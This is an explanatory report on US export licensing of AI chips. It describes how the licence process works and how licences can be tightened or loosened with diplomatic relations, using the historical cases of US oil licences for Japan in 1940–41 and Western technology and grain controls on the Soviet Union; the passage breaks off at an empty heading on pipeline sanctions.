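# Export licences for AI chips and the state of diplomatic relations

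## How an export licence works and how it can be tied to diplomacy

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer or destination, or for a named use. Governments have long required licences for arms, nuclear material and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since 2022 the United States has also required them for selling China the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Officials decide most licence applications one at a time and can revoke licences they have granted. In principle, a government can therefore practise conditional licensing, which means granting licences while it is on good terms with the buyer's government and limiting or stopping them when the two quarrel.

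The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, handles export licences for AI chips. It applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations cover American goods wherever they are, and some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. This second category matters for AI chips because Nvidia, the leading designer, has most of its chips made in Taiwan.

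### When a seller needs a licence

BIS can require a licence because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, or what the recipient will do with it. Item controls start from the Commerce Control List, which gives each kind of controlled good a code; advanced AI chips are 3A090. Destination controls depend on the country, so a seller may need a licence to ship a chip to China but not to Britain. End-user controls apply to named organisations, mainly through the Entity List, and sellers need a licence to send even ordinary goods to many of the companies on it. End-use controls apply to a purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China, whoever the buyer is.

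A destination control applies to a whole country, but two governments can bargain over the Entity List one company at a time.

For chips, the item control turns largely on a single number, total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing speed:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is the basic arithmetic of AI. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value that any of them gives.

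Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which are half as long but processed twice as fast. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for data in which half the values are zero, which the formula does not use. The A100 exceeds the main threshold in the chip rules, 4,800, by 4 percent. A separate test divides TPP by the chip's area, so that a designer cannot avoid the controls just by making smaller chips.

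### From application to shipment

The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for the licence and, once BIS grants it, is responsible for its terms. The buyer's government is not a party to the licence. *Part 750* of the BIS regulations, which covers how applications are processed, allows the Departments of Defense, Energy and State to review any application. Defense concentrates on national security and regional stability, Energy on nuclear proliferation, and State on a broader list that includes sanctions.

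BIS has nine days to approve an application, signal that it intends to deny it, send it back or refer it to the other departments. Those departments then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. If they disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee decides. A dissenting department can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to a review board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process should take no more than 90 days.

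In practice, a decision can take longer than the limit, because the count can pause while the applicant negotiates over conditions, while American officials check the recipient, and while the US government waits for another government's assurance about how the buyer will use the goods. These pauses also bring diplomacy into the ordinary procedure. If the buyer's government prevents a check on the recipient, BIS takes that into account in its decision.

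A licence for goods caps their quantity and dollar value, and generally lasts four years. It therefore authorises a limited flow of new deliveries and gives the buyer no standing right to more.

### Ways to tighten and loosen

American officials have at least six ways of adjusting this system to the state of relations.

| Action | Legal basis | Time to take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change the licence review policy | ECRA sections 1753 and 1754; EAR Parts 742 and 744 | On publication, or on a date BIS sets |
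| Send a letter to one company | ECRA section 1754; "is informed" provisions in EAR Part 744 | On receipt |
| List a buyer | ECRA section 1754; EAR section 744.11 | On publication, after a committee vote |
| Set a quota or condition | ECRA section 1756; EAR section 750.7 | When BIS issues the licence |
| Suspend or revoke an issued licence | ECRA sections 1753 and 1754; EAR section 750.8 | At once, without notice |
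| Stay a rule | ECRA sections 1754 and 1762 | Within days |

These are legal minimums, and they leave out the weeks or months that departments may spend agreeing on a text. But the law itself adds little delay. American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait before the final version takes effect, but section 1762 of ECRA exempts export control rules from these requirements. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on 5 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 9 November.

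A licence review policy sets the starting point from which officials judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts. In October 2022, BIS adopted a presumption of denial for equipment going to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories, and case-by-case review for factories in China owned by multinationals. Its January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 chip loosened the policy to case-by-case review. After such a change, a seller still has to apply for a licence, and officials can still refuse or delay it.

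Changes to the chip rules can still be large. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent US changes cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54.

The quickest way for BIS to impose a new licence requirement is to write to a single company. BIS informs the company that certain exports now need a licence, usually because the goods might be put to a prohibited use. Nvidia received such a letter in August 2022 covering the A100 and its successor, the H100, several weeks before BIS published general rules. The requirement binds only the recipient, so BIS must write to competitors separately or follow up with a rule.

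Listing a buyer restricts everyone who might supply it. The interagency End-User Review Committee adds buyers to the list by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove them. A single department can therefore hold up a removal that diplomats have promised.

Licence conditions can still apply after delivery. BIS may, for instance, require the buyer to report on the goods or forbid it to pass them on. But under section 750.7, if an item later becomes exportable without a licence, those conditions no longer bind earlier buyers. A concession on future sales can therefore also reduce control over goods already sold.

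The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has broad power to revoke an export licence. When it revised the provision in 2011, it made clear that it did not need to find or expect a violation, and that a foreign policy interest arising after it had issued the licence could be enough (BIS, 2011). BIS can stop a transaction at any stage, and can order a carrier to return a shipment already on its way or unload it at any port of call.

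Revoking a licence does not bring back chips that have already reached the buyer, who can keep running them. The chips remain under American jurisdiction, so reselling them to another country may still need permission, and BIS can punish violations.

A stay formally suspends a rule but leaves its text in place, so the rule takes effect again when the suspension ends. BIS has used one for the Affiliates Rule, which in 2025 extended company listings to the listed companies' affiliates. A stay lets a negotiator offer a concession now and keep a threat for later, but the other side can see when the stay expires.

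### Why the power to interrupt trade gives influence

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which distinguishes two ways trade adds to a country's power. The supply effect is that a country obtains goods that make it stronger, especially in war. The influence effect is that it gains power over its trading partners because it can stop trading with them. A partner that would suffer from a stoppage has a reason to avoid giving offence, even if trade never stops.

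The strength of that hold depends on what the partner would lose. The loss is greater when the partner gains a lot from the trade, and when finding another supplier or doing without would be slow and painful. The supplier's own losses weaken the hold, since a threat that would ruin its exporters is less convincing. Hirschman's main example was German trade with eastern Europe in the 1930s. *Economics and Security in Statecraft and Scholarship* (Mastanduno, 1998) also treats it as a classic case of a large country using trade to make weaker ones politically dependent.

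Selling chips to a rival may make the rival dependent on the seller, which gives the seller influence, but it also gives the rival computing power. Refusing to sell withholds that computing power but leaves the seller with less trade it can threaten to cut off.

Some modern statistical evidence supports the theory. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, find that when a country's threats to disrupt trade become more credible, the two sides engage and negotiate more. They also find that when relations worsen, countries adjust their trade to build up power ahead of future disputes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), the study finds that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less influence than the size of its economy would suggest.

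This is evidence that the ability to interrupt trade leads governments to negotiate, but weaker evidence that they then make concessions. The result on worsening relations is also a problem for conditional licensing, because it implies that dependence changes while diplomats are using it as leverage.

### Tactical linkage and strategic embargo

Governments restrict trade with rivals for different reasons, and the same licence refusal can serve any of them. *Economic Containment* (1992), the political scientist Michael Mastanduno's history of Western controls on trade with the Soviet bloc, distinguishes several strategies. Economic warfare aims to weaken the rival's whole economy. A strategic embargo denies only goods that would add significantly to the rival's military strength. In tactical linkage, a government bargains for particular changes in the rival's conduct by offering or withholding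 trade. In structural linkage, it keeps trade flowing steadily in the hope of changing the rival's interests over the long run.

Conditional licensing is a form of tactical linkage. By contrast, the restrictions that the United States and its allies placed on technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994 were mainly a strategic embargo. The allies coordinated them through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose members met regularly in Paris to negotiate lists of items to deny.

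An embargo succeeds to the extent that it holds the rival back. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, cite a 1978 estimate by the head of the Pentagon's export control effort that controls on Soviet electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years, though they add that the effect of controls is hard to separate from that of the Soviet economy's own inefficiency. Linkage succeeds only if the rival changes its behaviour, however large a lead the controls produce.

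Linkage also differs from an embargo in that the supplier must be ready to license a sale, because otherwise the buyer gets nothing for cooperating. An embargo can succeed without ever being lifted. If officials believe that a chip would be dangerous in a rival's hands during a crisis, selling it in a friendlier year does not remove the danger, because the rival will still have the chip when the crisis comes.

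The boundary is not always clear, partly because almost anything can have some military use. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, notes that attempts to deny strategic goods in the world wars ended in embargoes on nearly everything. Lind and Mastanduno find a similar but slower tendency in CoCom, whose lists grew over time. A supplier that begins with linkage may therefore gradually move towards a standing embargo and no longer be able to reward the buyer.

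### Three tests

Three questions help to judge whether licences can follow relations in any given case.

American law clearly allows the government to tighten export controls quickly. But a cut-off has little force if other countries can sell the same thing, and a long public debate beforehand gives the buyer time to stockpile, or buy more than it currently needs in case supply stops. A letter that takes effect on receipt leaves much less time for this than a proposed rule would.

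**Will the buyer believe a promise to loosen?** The buyer has to compare what happens if it cooperates with what happens if it does not. Let V be the value of continued deliveries, C the cost of the concession, p the chance of deliveries if the buyer concedes and q the chance if it refuses. Conceding makes sense only if

(p − q) × V > C

Suppose the buyer values deliveries at 10 and would lose 3 by conceding. If the chance of delivery is 0.8 with the concession (p) and 0.2 without it (q), conceding brings an expected gain of 6, which outweighs the loss. If the buyer comes to doubt the promise and puts p at 0.4, the gain falls to 2 and it should refuse, although the threat is as strong as before. The power to revoke a licence without notice makes q smaller, but it can make p smaller too.

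The economist Alasdair Smith argued about East–West trade that the United States may have ended up in the worst position, with a reputation for imposing embargoes that do not work. Such a supplier is distrusted for using trade as a weapon but gains little influence from it. In Smith's formal model, expectations of this kind also affect where multinational companies invest, and therefore how exposed they are to an embargo.

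**Does a cut-off affect goods already delivered?** Chips and aircraft are durable goods that keep working for years after delivery, whereas oil, reactor fuel and process chemicals are used up. If a country has received 100,000 AI chips a year for three years and deliveries then stop, it still has 300,000 chips. A year later, ignoring breakdowns, it has three-quarters of the chips it would otherwise have had. By contrast, a country that imports all its oil and holds six months' reserves runs out after six months. In the inequality, the installed stock of chips lowers V, because the buyer loses only the additional chips.

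Chips the buyer already has do become slow relative to newer ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years, so a four-year-old chip may have around a seventh of the speed of a new one. This pressure builds slowly, and a diplomatic dispute may be over before the buyer feels much of it. By contrast, a buyer with remote access uses chips in someone else's data centre over a network. It has no installed stock of its own, and the owner of the data centre can end the service.

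## American oil licences for Japan, 1940–41

In 1940 the United States wanted to restrain Japan, which was at war in China and bought most of its oil from America. Over the next year the US government built a licensing system that it could have used to raise or lower oil sales as relations changed. Officials instead used the system to stop oil sales altogether, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor about four months later.

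### Fuel and scrap metal under licence

The United States began with "moral embargoes", which had no legal force. In July 1938 the State Department told aircraft makers that it strongly opposed sales to countries that bombed civilians, and in December 1939 it asked oil companies to stop giving Japan technical information on making aviation fuel. A 1911 commercial treaty prevented the United States from singling out Japanese trade, so in July 1939 the government gave six months' notice that it would end the treaty.

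The Export Control Act of 2 July 1940 allowed the President to ban or restrict exports of military equipment, munitions, tools and materials whenever he considered it necessary for national defence.

President Franklin Roosevelt's cabinet disagreed about how far to restrict oil exports to Japan. On 19 July Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, proposed stopping them entirely. Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, replied that this could push Japan into war with Britain, but he accepted limits on aviation fuel. A week later Roosevelt required licences for aviation gasoline of 87 octane or higher. (Aircraft engines need high-octane fuel, which resists igniting too early.) *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo* (Ahn, 2024) discusses the work of the historian Jonathan Utley, who explains the threshold as a compromise that protected the 100-octane fuel American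 military aircraft used but still let Japan buy 86 octane and below.

The July restrictions also covered heavy scrap steel, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. Welles assured the Japanese ambassador that licensing oil and scrap was not an embargo, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. In September, the month Japan obtained bases in northern French Indochina, Roosevelt extended the controls to all iron and steel scrap. The ambassador warned that Japan might regard the extension as an unfriendly act.

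Japan responded to the partial controls by buying more oil. In figures that Ahn reproduces, its total oil imports rose by about a fifth between 1939 and 1940, and its imports of ordinary gasoline more than doubled. The Japanese government brought orders forward, exceeded its own import limits and switched between products. By February 1941 these special purchases had reached 1.37 million kilolitres, or about 8.6 million barrels. American officials suspected that Japanese buyers were mixing aviation fuel into ordinary fuel and separating it again in Japan.

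In March 1941 US naval intelligence concluded that restricting aviation gasoline alone was pointless, because Japan could refine its own, and that only a complete oil embargo, joined by America's allies, would do real damage. The same analysis predicted that such an embargo would leave Japan no option but to seize the Netherlands East Indies, now Indonesia. The colony had large oilfields, and the Netherlands was under German occupation.

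According to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Welles)* (Welles, 1941), Roosevelt told Ambassador Kichisaburo Nomura on 24 July 1941 that he had allowed oil sales to continue because a cut-off would have given Japan an incentive or pretext to move on the Indies. Continued sales were thus an inducement to keep the peace, although nobody had written that bargain into a licence.

### Two permissions for every shipment

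By July 1941 Japan was moving into southern Indochina, closer to the Dutch East Indies. Roosevelt's cabinet agreed on 18 July to freeze Japanese assets in the United States. Roosevelt still opposed a full oil embargo at that meeting, and on 24 July he told the cabinet that he preferred to put a noose around Japan's neck without yet pulling it tight. Daniel Bell, who attended for the Treasury, noted that Roosevelt did not want to exempt oil from the freeze but expected to be able to change how officials applied it from day to day without issuing a new order.

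This was an almost pure case of conditional licensing. When the freeze took effect on 26 July, the White House (1941) announced that the freeze brought all financial and trade transactions involving Japanese interests under government control. Time magazine compared it to a loaded gun that the President had pointed but not fired. The United Press Association's *Trade Strangled*, a report from London that week, said that individual licences might relax the measures, to an extent that could depend on Japan's actions.

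An oil shipment now needed two approvals. The export control authorities had to license the oil. The buyer then had to ask the Foreign Funds Control Committee, three officials from the State, Treasury and Justice departments, to release dollars from a frozen account to pay for it. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, led the committee. It could stop a licensed sale just by leaving the buyer's application unanswered.

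On 29 July Acheson told the committee that Welles thought it best to take no action on Japanese applications for the time being. The next day George Luthringer, a State Department economist, set out a timetable for what might follow:

- For two weeks, officials would issue no licences, watch how Japan reacted and avoid revealing their general policy.
- For the next two months, they would license individual trades of Japanese silk for American oil, up to the average quantity of 1935–36.
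- If political conditions improved, the two governments would then agree on limited trade for the longer term.

Roosevelt approved a similar plan on 31 July, marking the letter that proposed it "SW OK. FDR". *The Under Secretary of State (Welles) to President Roosevelt* recommended allowing exports of lower-grade petroleum products up to their normal 1935–36 amounts. The funds committee would first hold oil applications "without action", then grant them in line with the export policy.

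Welles revoked the existing oil licences at midnight on 1 August, and buyers had to apply again under the new limits. The *Nelson Evening Mail*, a New Zealand newspaper, reported this under the headline *No Oil for Japan* (1941), but the order it described still permitted pre-war quantities of fuels unsuitable for aircraft.

The system was now formally ready to resume limited sales. The Treasury Department (1941) told the State Department on 7 August that it would deny oil applications "except where an export license has been issued". But it also raised the new question of whether Japan should be able to spend frozen dollars at all while it had other money available in the Americas. On 11 August the State Department reported that it had issued some new oil licences for Japan. A note to *The Acting Secretary of State to Collectors of Customs* (Welles, 1941) shows that these exports still required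 the Treasury's permission.

Acheson reported on 16 August that Japan had applied for about $2.1 million of oil and held export licences for only $180,000 of it, less than 9 percent. His committee was blocking payment even for that. From August onwards, according to Ahn, the committee refused every request from the Japanese embassy to release money for oil. Japan therefore received no oil under a quota that would have allowed substantial sales, and Roosevelt never had to announce a total embargo.

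The cut-off also depended on the British and the Dutch, since Japan could otherwise have bought oil from them. Both stopped their sales but wanted to know whether the United States would persist, and whether it would help defend their colonies. In late September the State Department told them that its freeze had ended oil exports to Japan and asked them to keep their own restrictions in place, which they agreed to do. Luthringer's planned two-week pause had become a policy shared by all three governments, which made it harder to reverse.

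### Did Roosevelt intend an embargo?

Irvine Anderson, a historian of the oil trade, argued in 1975 that Roosevelt meant some oil exports to continue but that a "bureaucratic tangle" prevented it. Utley agreed about Roosevelt's intention but argued that Acheson imposed the embargo on his own initiative. Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy*, a history of the financial measures, makes a similar argument. According to a summary by its publisher, the U.S. Naval Institute, Roosevelt wanted a temporary measure to bring Japan "to its senses, not its knees", and Acheson manoeuvred to deny it dollars.

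The July papers support much of this. Roosevelt had just argued against an embargo in cabinet, and the policy he approved included a quota. As late as 28 August, when Nomura protested that no oil was arriving, Roosevelt answered that sales could proceed within the quota.

Ahn argues that Roosevelt and his secretary of state, Cordell Hull, tacitly approved the cut-off. On 31 July Roosevelt signed a letter stating that the committee was holding applications, and he had left its policy open to daily adjustment. Nomura's protest gave both men a clear opportunity to intervene, and neither did. Hull had already called a complete oil cut-off a deserved penalty for the move into Indochina. Roosevelt may also have had a domestic reason not to intervene, since The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* suggests that he feared looking like an appeaser if he overruled Acheson.

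The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they describe different months. In July Roosevelt chose an adjustable control that began with a short pause, and there is little sign that he had decided on a permanent embargo. By late September he had let the pause run for two months, and his State Department was asking allies to continue it. Acheson's committee created the embargo, which could not have lasted without Roosevelt's acceptance.

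### How long the oil would last

Miller, whose figures Ahn cites, put Japan's oil demand in 1938 at 7.31 million kilolitres, or about 46 million barrels. Japan, its colonies and Manchuria produced 15 percent of this. Imports supplied the rest, and the United States provided about three-quarters of total demand.

However, *Choke Hold* (Wolborsky, 1994), a US Air Force thesis on the wartime attack on Japanese oil, puts Japan's reserve at 43 million barrels in July 1941. At the 1938 rate of use, Japan needed about 39 million barrels a year beyond its own production, so the reserve would have lasted about 13 months without imports.

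Foreign observers at the time had much less certain figures. Warships Research's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024) summarises a report from the American naval attaché in Tokyo. He had estimates of total stocks from 6.0 to 10.8 million tons and thought the higher figure closer to the truth. His Dutch source put yearly use at around 5 million tons of crude oil and 0.94 million tons of gasoline. A newspaper article in Papers Past gave a reserve of only 15 million barrels against yearly imports of 40 million.

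| Estimate | Reserve | Yearly use or shortfall | Months it would last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolborsky's reserve, Miller's 1938 demand less home production | 43 million barrels | 39 million barrels | 13 |
| Naval attaché, low | 6.0 million tons | 5.9 million tons | 12 |
| Naval attaché, high | 10.8 million tons | 5.9 million tons | 22 |
| Newspaper article in Papers Past | 15 million barrels | 40 million barrels | 4–5 |

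Wolborsky says the reserve would have run out in under two years. To make 43 million barrels last 24 months, Japan would have had to cut its total use to about 62 percent of the 1938 level while fighting a war in China. The navy alone was using about a million barrels a month.

Japanese leaders had less time than even these figures suggest, because they needed to keep some oil for fighting. If commanders wanted at least 30 million barrels in hand at the start of a war, Japan could use at most 13 million during negotiations. That would last about seven months at the slow rate of 1.8 million barrels a month, but only about four at the 1938 rate.

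Military leaders made this argument at an Imperial Conference, a meeting before the Emperor, on 6 September. They warned that liquid fuel stocks would shrink severely by mid-1942 even if civilians used none, while American forces grew stronger. The conference approved preparations for war if the United States rejected Japan's demands, which included restoring trade. WW2 Days' *Japanese Weigh Diplomacy vs. War with U.S* gives early October as the deadline for diplomacy.

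The deadline slipped slightly. On 12 October the foreign minister was still telling his colleagues that there was room for agreement, according to JACAR, the Japanese government's online archive of Asian historical records. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe resigned that month, and Hideki Tojo, the war minister, replaced him. The oil payments were also still under discussion. Sheehan (2009), in *General Rikarute 5.gen.0003*, reproduces an American account in which Tokyo learned on 16 October that Hull wanted to postpone the matter until the new government took shape. A few weeks' delay did Washington no harm, but Japan was meanwhile drawing down its reserve.

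### Could Japan have bought relief?

The pressure led Japan's government to propose, on 8 August, a meeting between Konoe and Roosevelt to discuss oil and Indochina. But Japan had little reason to think that a concession it could accept would restart deliveries. On 24 July Roosevelt had offered to seek a guarantee of Indochina's neutrality if Japanese forces withdrew, but he had not said how much oil Japan would then receive. The United States later demanded withdrawal from China as well, which the Japanese army regarded as an unbearable loss of face.

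The administration was also not eager to trade oil for concessions. On 9 August Welles told Alexander Cadogan, a senior British diplomat, that the United States should use the talks to postpone a war it might not be able to avoid, and should not ease any economic measure during them. A modest concession would therefore have done little to improve Japan's chance of getting oil.

In November, Roosevelt's note to Hull, *President Roosevelt to the Secretary of State*, outlined a six-month arrangement in which Japan would receive "some oil and rice now — more later". In return, Japan would send no more troops to Indochina, the Manchurian border or anywhere further south. Hull never made Japan such an offer. It would have come very late, because Japanese leaders had decided early in November to open hostilities at the beginning of December.

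### Did the embargo cause the war?

Wolborsky quotes Vice Admiral Hoshina, head of the Naval Affairs Bureau, as saying Japan went to war with the United States because of "the stoppage of oil imports." According to ibiblio's *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political*, a Japanese military history, planners had long hoped to obtain oil from the Indies peacefully. That became impossible once the Dutch joined the cut-off.

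But Japan had been interested in expanding south for years. The judgment of the Tokyo war crimes tribunal, also on ibiblio, traces the southward advance to November 1938, when ministers decided to capture the Chinese island of Hainan. The army and navy made the "Southern Advance" national policy in July 1940, a year before the freeze. Continued American oil sales also did not stop Japan from deciding to enter southern Indochina.

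The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), which drew on Japanese records and interviews with surviving leaders, found that Japan was in effect committed to war by mid-October 1941. The Japanese assumptions it lists behind the decision are mostly about opportunity: that Germany had neutralised the Soviet threat, that Britain was on the defensive, and that American forces in the Pacific were too weak to stop a rapid conquest. The list includes oil as one of several materials that Japan would extract from the conquered territories. The report mentions separately that the embargo gravely concerned the navy, at a time when some naval and civilian groups doubted that Japan could win a long war.

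American officials had judged the risk differently. Acheson believed that no rational Japanese leader would attack a much stronger country. *Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* argued that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an embargo by promptly moving against the Indies. Japan did hold back at first, and officials could take its silence in early August as a sign that the policy was working.

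The embargo largely explains why Japan attacked in 1941, though not why it wanted the Indies. Japanese leaders could otherwise have waited to see whether Germany's victories lasted. Instead, the sceptics in the navy had to weigh a war they might lose against a fleet that would eventually run out of fuel. If officials had released the money for oil purchases under the 1935–36 quota, Japan might still have advanced south, but its oil reserve would have shrunk more slowly, weakening the case for attacking before the end of the year.

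## Western technology licences for the Soviet Union and China, 1972–99

In 1941 the United States needed only Britain and the Netherlands to help cut off Japan's oil. When it used technology licences to put pressure on the Soviet Union in the 1970s and 1980s, it depended on more than a dozen allies, most of which wanted to keep trading. The same allies also controlled exports to China. Those controls loosened as China's relations with the West improved, then partly tightened again after 1989.

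### How CoCom worked

CoCom, the allies' committee in Paris, began work in January 1950. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, described it in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of its *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979). By 1953 CoCom had fifteen members: the United States, Canada, Japan and twelve others, including Britain, France, West Germany and Italy. The members had a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, and none had a legal duty to follow the committee's decisions.

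CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with possible military uses. The industrial list caused most of the arguments. Some goods on it were under embargo, and members could sell others only in limited quantities. They could sell a third group freely if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

A government that wanted to sell an embargoed item had to ask CoCom for an exception, which every member had to approve. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, mostly for computers. In 1977 CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. American exporters used the procedure most, receiving nearly half of the exceptions approved in 1978.

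Under the consensus rule, the United States could veto an ally's sale of anything on the list but could not add to the list by itself, so the allies could go on selling items that only Washington controlled. American officials' only other hold over the allies was their control over the resale of American products. A French company, for example, needed an American licence to resell an American product to the Soviet Union, even if it had owned the product for years.

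### Selling to the Soviet Union under détente

In 1969 Congress replaced its early cold war export law with one that treated exporting as a right, which the government could limit only in particular circumstances. The new law suited détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers, and the Nixon and Ford administrations licensed some large projects. The best known was the Kama River plant, the largest truck factory in the world, which received an IBM computer and other American equipment.

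OTA's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1983), an update of the earlier study, describes what happened to the factory when relations changed. The US government had known since 1977 that the Soviet military was using Kama trucks, and it later had evidence of them in Afghanistan. The Secretary of Commerce held that nobody had violated the licences, because they had not restricted how the Soviet Union could use the equipment.

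After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter stopped further exports to the plant, which blocked a truck engine assembly line from the American company Ingersoll-Rand. Comau, a division of Fiat, contracted to supply a replacement. The Reagan administration told Congress that the refusal had greatly delayed Soviet engine production, so the cut-off had some effect on the plant's growth. But the plant kept everything it already had, and the cut-off could not stop it from making trucks.

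### Conditioned flexibility

By 1978 US–Soviet relations had cooled, and some of Carter's advisers wanted trade policy to reflect this. One of them, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, argued for "conditioned flexibility", which was in effect conditional licensing. His essay in *Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, 1978) starts from the view that the rivalry had entered a new phase in the late 1960s and that economic policy had to adapt to it.

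Carter tried it that summer, when Soviet courts were putting dissidents on trial. In July he refused Sperry Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He also began to require licences for equipment for finding and producing oil and gas, a field in which American companies were strong.

The oil controls were at first only a threat. A government paper in the CIA's *Papers for SIG-IEP Circulation* says they were intended as a "flexible tool of foreign policy". Officials approved every application until late 1980, when they revoked a licence for Dresser Industries to supply a drill-bit factory. For about two years, the United States had the power to interrupt the trade but hardly used it, much as Hirschman's theory recommends. But Soviet treatment of dissidents did not improve.

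The TASS refusal shows how hard it can be to loosen controls again. Carter reversed it in April 1979, nine months later, but the contract went to a French company. West German officials told OTA's researchers that they found the changes bewildering, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. The prevailing view in Bonn was that re-export licences should not depend on the current state of human rights in the Soviet Union. Huntington saw that dependence as the purpose of the policy, but it made American suppliers unpredictable for an ally whose factories were waiting for American parts.

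### The halt of January 1980

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. Carter's National Security Council agreed on a response on 2 January, and he announced it two days later in *Address by President Carter to the Nation* (1980). He said the United States would license no high technology or other strategic goods for the Soviet Union until it had revised its licensing policy.

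Within days, the Commerce Department stopped processing applications and suspended licences it had already issued. More than 1,000 licences were returned. According to OTA, officials cancelled over 500 of these without review because the licence had expired or the goods had already left. They then reinstated 281 and revoked 120.

In the spring the Commerce Department began to process applications again under stricter guidelines. It applied a presumption of denial to the technology for manufacturing oil and gas exploration equipment, but a presumption of approval to the finished equipment. The Soviet Union could therefore buy drill bits more easily than the means of making them, so it kept buying from the supplier. The policy on high technology was much harsher, and officials refused every application in the 18 months to September 1981.

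The United States also stopped asking CoCom for exceptions for the Soviet Union, apart from a few categories such as health and safety, and persuaded the other members to do the same. This was a diplomatic success, but it covered only goods on the CoCom list. European companies took over several large contracts that American companies could no longer fulfil.

### Why the grain embargo failed

Carter's response centred on grain exports. The United States had agreed to sell the Soviet Union up to 25 million tonnes of wheat and maize between October 1979 and September 1980. A 1975 agreement protected the first 8 million tonnes from export controls, and Carter withheld the other 17 million.

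Vice President Walter Mondale had argued against this in a memorandum the day before the announcement. He thought that the United States gained from keeping the Soviet market, that losing farmers' support could weaken Carter's ability to stand up to the Soviet Union, and that there was "something particularly grubby about using food as a weapon".

Grain also seemed a good choice because it is consumable, the Soviet Union needed it to feed livestock, and the 1979 harvest had been poor. The United States supplied about three-quarters of Soviet grain imports. The US Department of Agriculture expected the embargo to leave the Soviet Union 9 million tonnes short by mid-1980, and officials predicted that farmers would have to slaughter animals they could not feed.

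Whether this happened depended on the other exporters. Canada, Australia and the European Economic Community promised not to replace American grain, but in practice they took this to mean that they would sell no more than their "normal" amounts. Argentina refused to take part. The figures that OTA reproduces show what followed:

| Year (July–June) | Soviet imports from the United States (million tonnes) | From other countries (million tonnes) | US share |
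|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–79 | 11.2 | 3.9 | 74% |
| 1979–80 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 50% |
| 1980–81 | 8.0 | 26.0 | 24% |
| 1981–82 | 15.3 | 29.7 | 34% |

The Soviet Union replaced about half of the missing grain in the first half of 1980 and nearly all of it in the second half. Estimates of the final shortfall for 1979–80 range from about 3 to 6 million tonnes. Meat production fell by 2.6 percent in 1980, though some analysts thought it was falling anyway. Record meat imports kept consumption steady. There was no forced slaughter, and Soviet herds were larger in January 1981 than a year earlier.

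The United States had a stronger monopoly in superphosphoric acid, which the Soviet Union used in fertiliser. American producers made 90 percent of the world's supply, and Carter banned exports of the acid in February 1980. By the end of the year, the Soviet Union had reportedly found another supplier for only about 5 percent of the acid, but had replaced half of it with phosphate rock from Morocco and Mexico. Because the rock was harder to process, the ban was inconvenient, but it probably did little damage to the harvest.

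The embargo also added slightly more than $2 billion to the US federal budget, because the government supported grain prices. Supporters argued that the Soviet Union had paid as much as $1 billion extra for replacement grain, while critics replied that lower prices on some of its purchases largely offset this. OTA judged that the embargo had probably cost the American economy at least as much as the Soviet economy.

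Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the grain embargo, and as President he lifted it on 24 April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and others stood on the Polish border. Officials who wanted to keep the embargo said it was just starting to work, since the Soviet Union had suffered a second bad harvest and run down its stocks. They may have been right about the stocks, but by then other countries were selling the Soviet Union more than six times as much grain as before the embargo.

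In 1982, after the embargo had ended, Reagan offered the Soviet Union 23 million tonnes of grain with a guarantee against future embargoes. The Soviet Union declined, apparently because it had decided to depend less on American farmers. Congress also made further embargoes harder to impose. A 1981 law required compensation for farmers if a future President singled out their exports, and a 1982 law protected contracts for delivery within 270 days, except in a war or national emergency.

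### The pipeline sanctions

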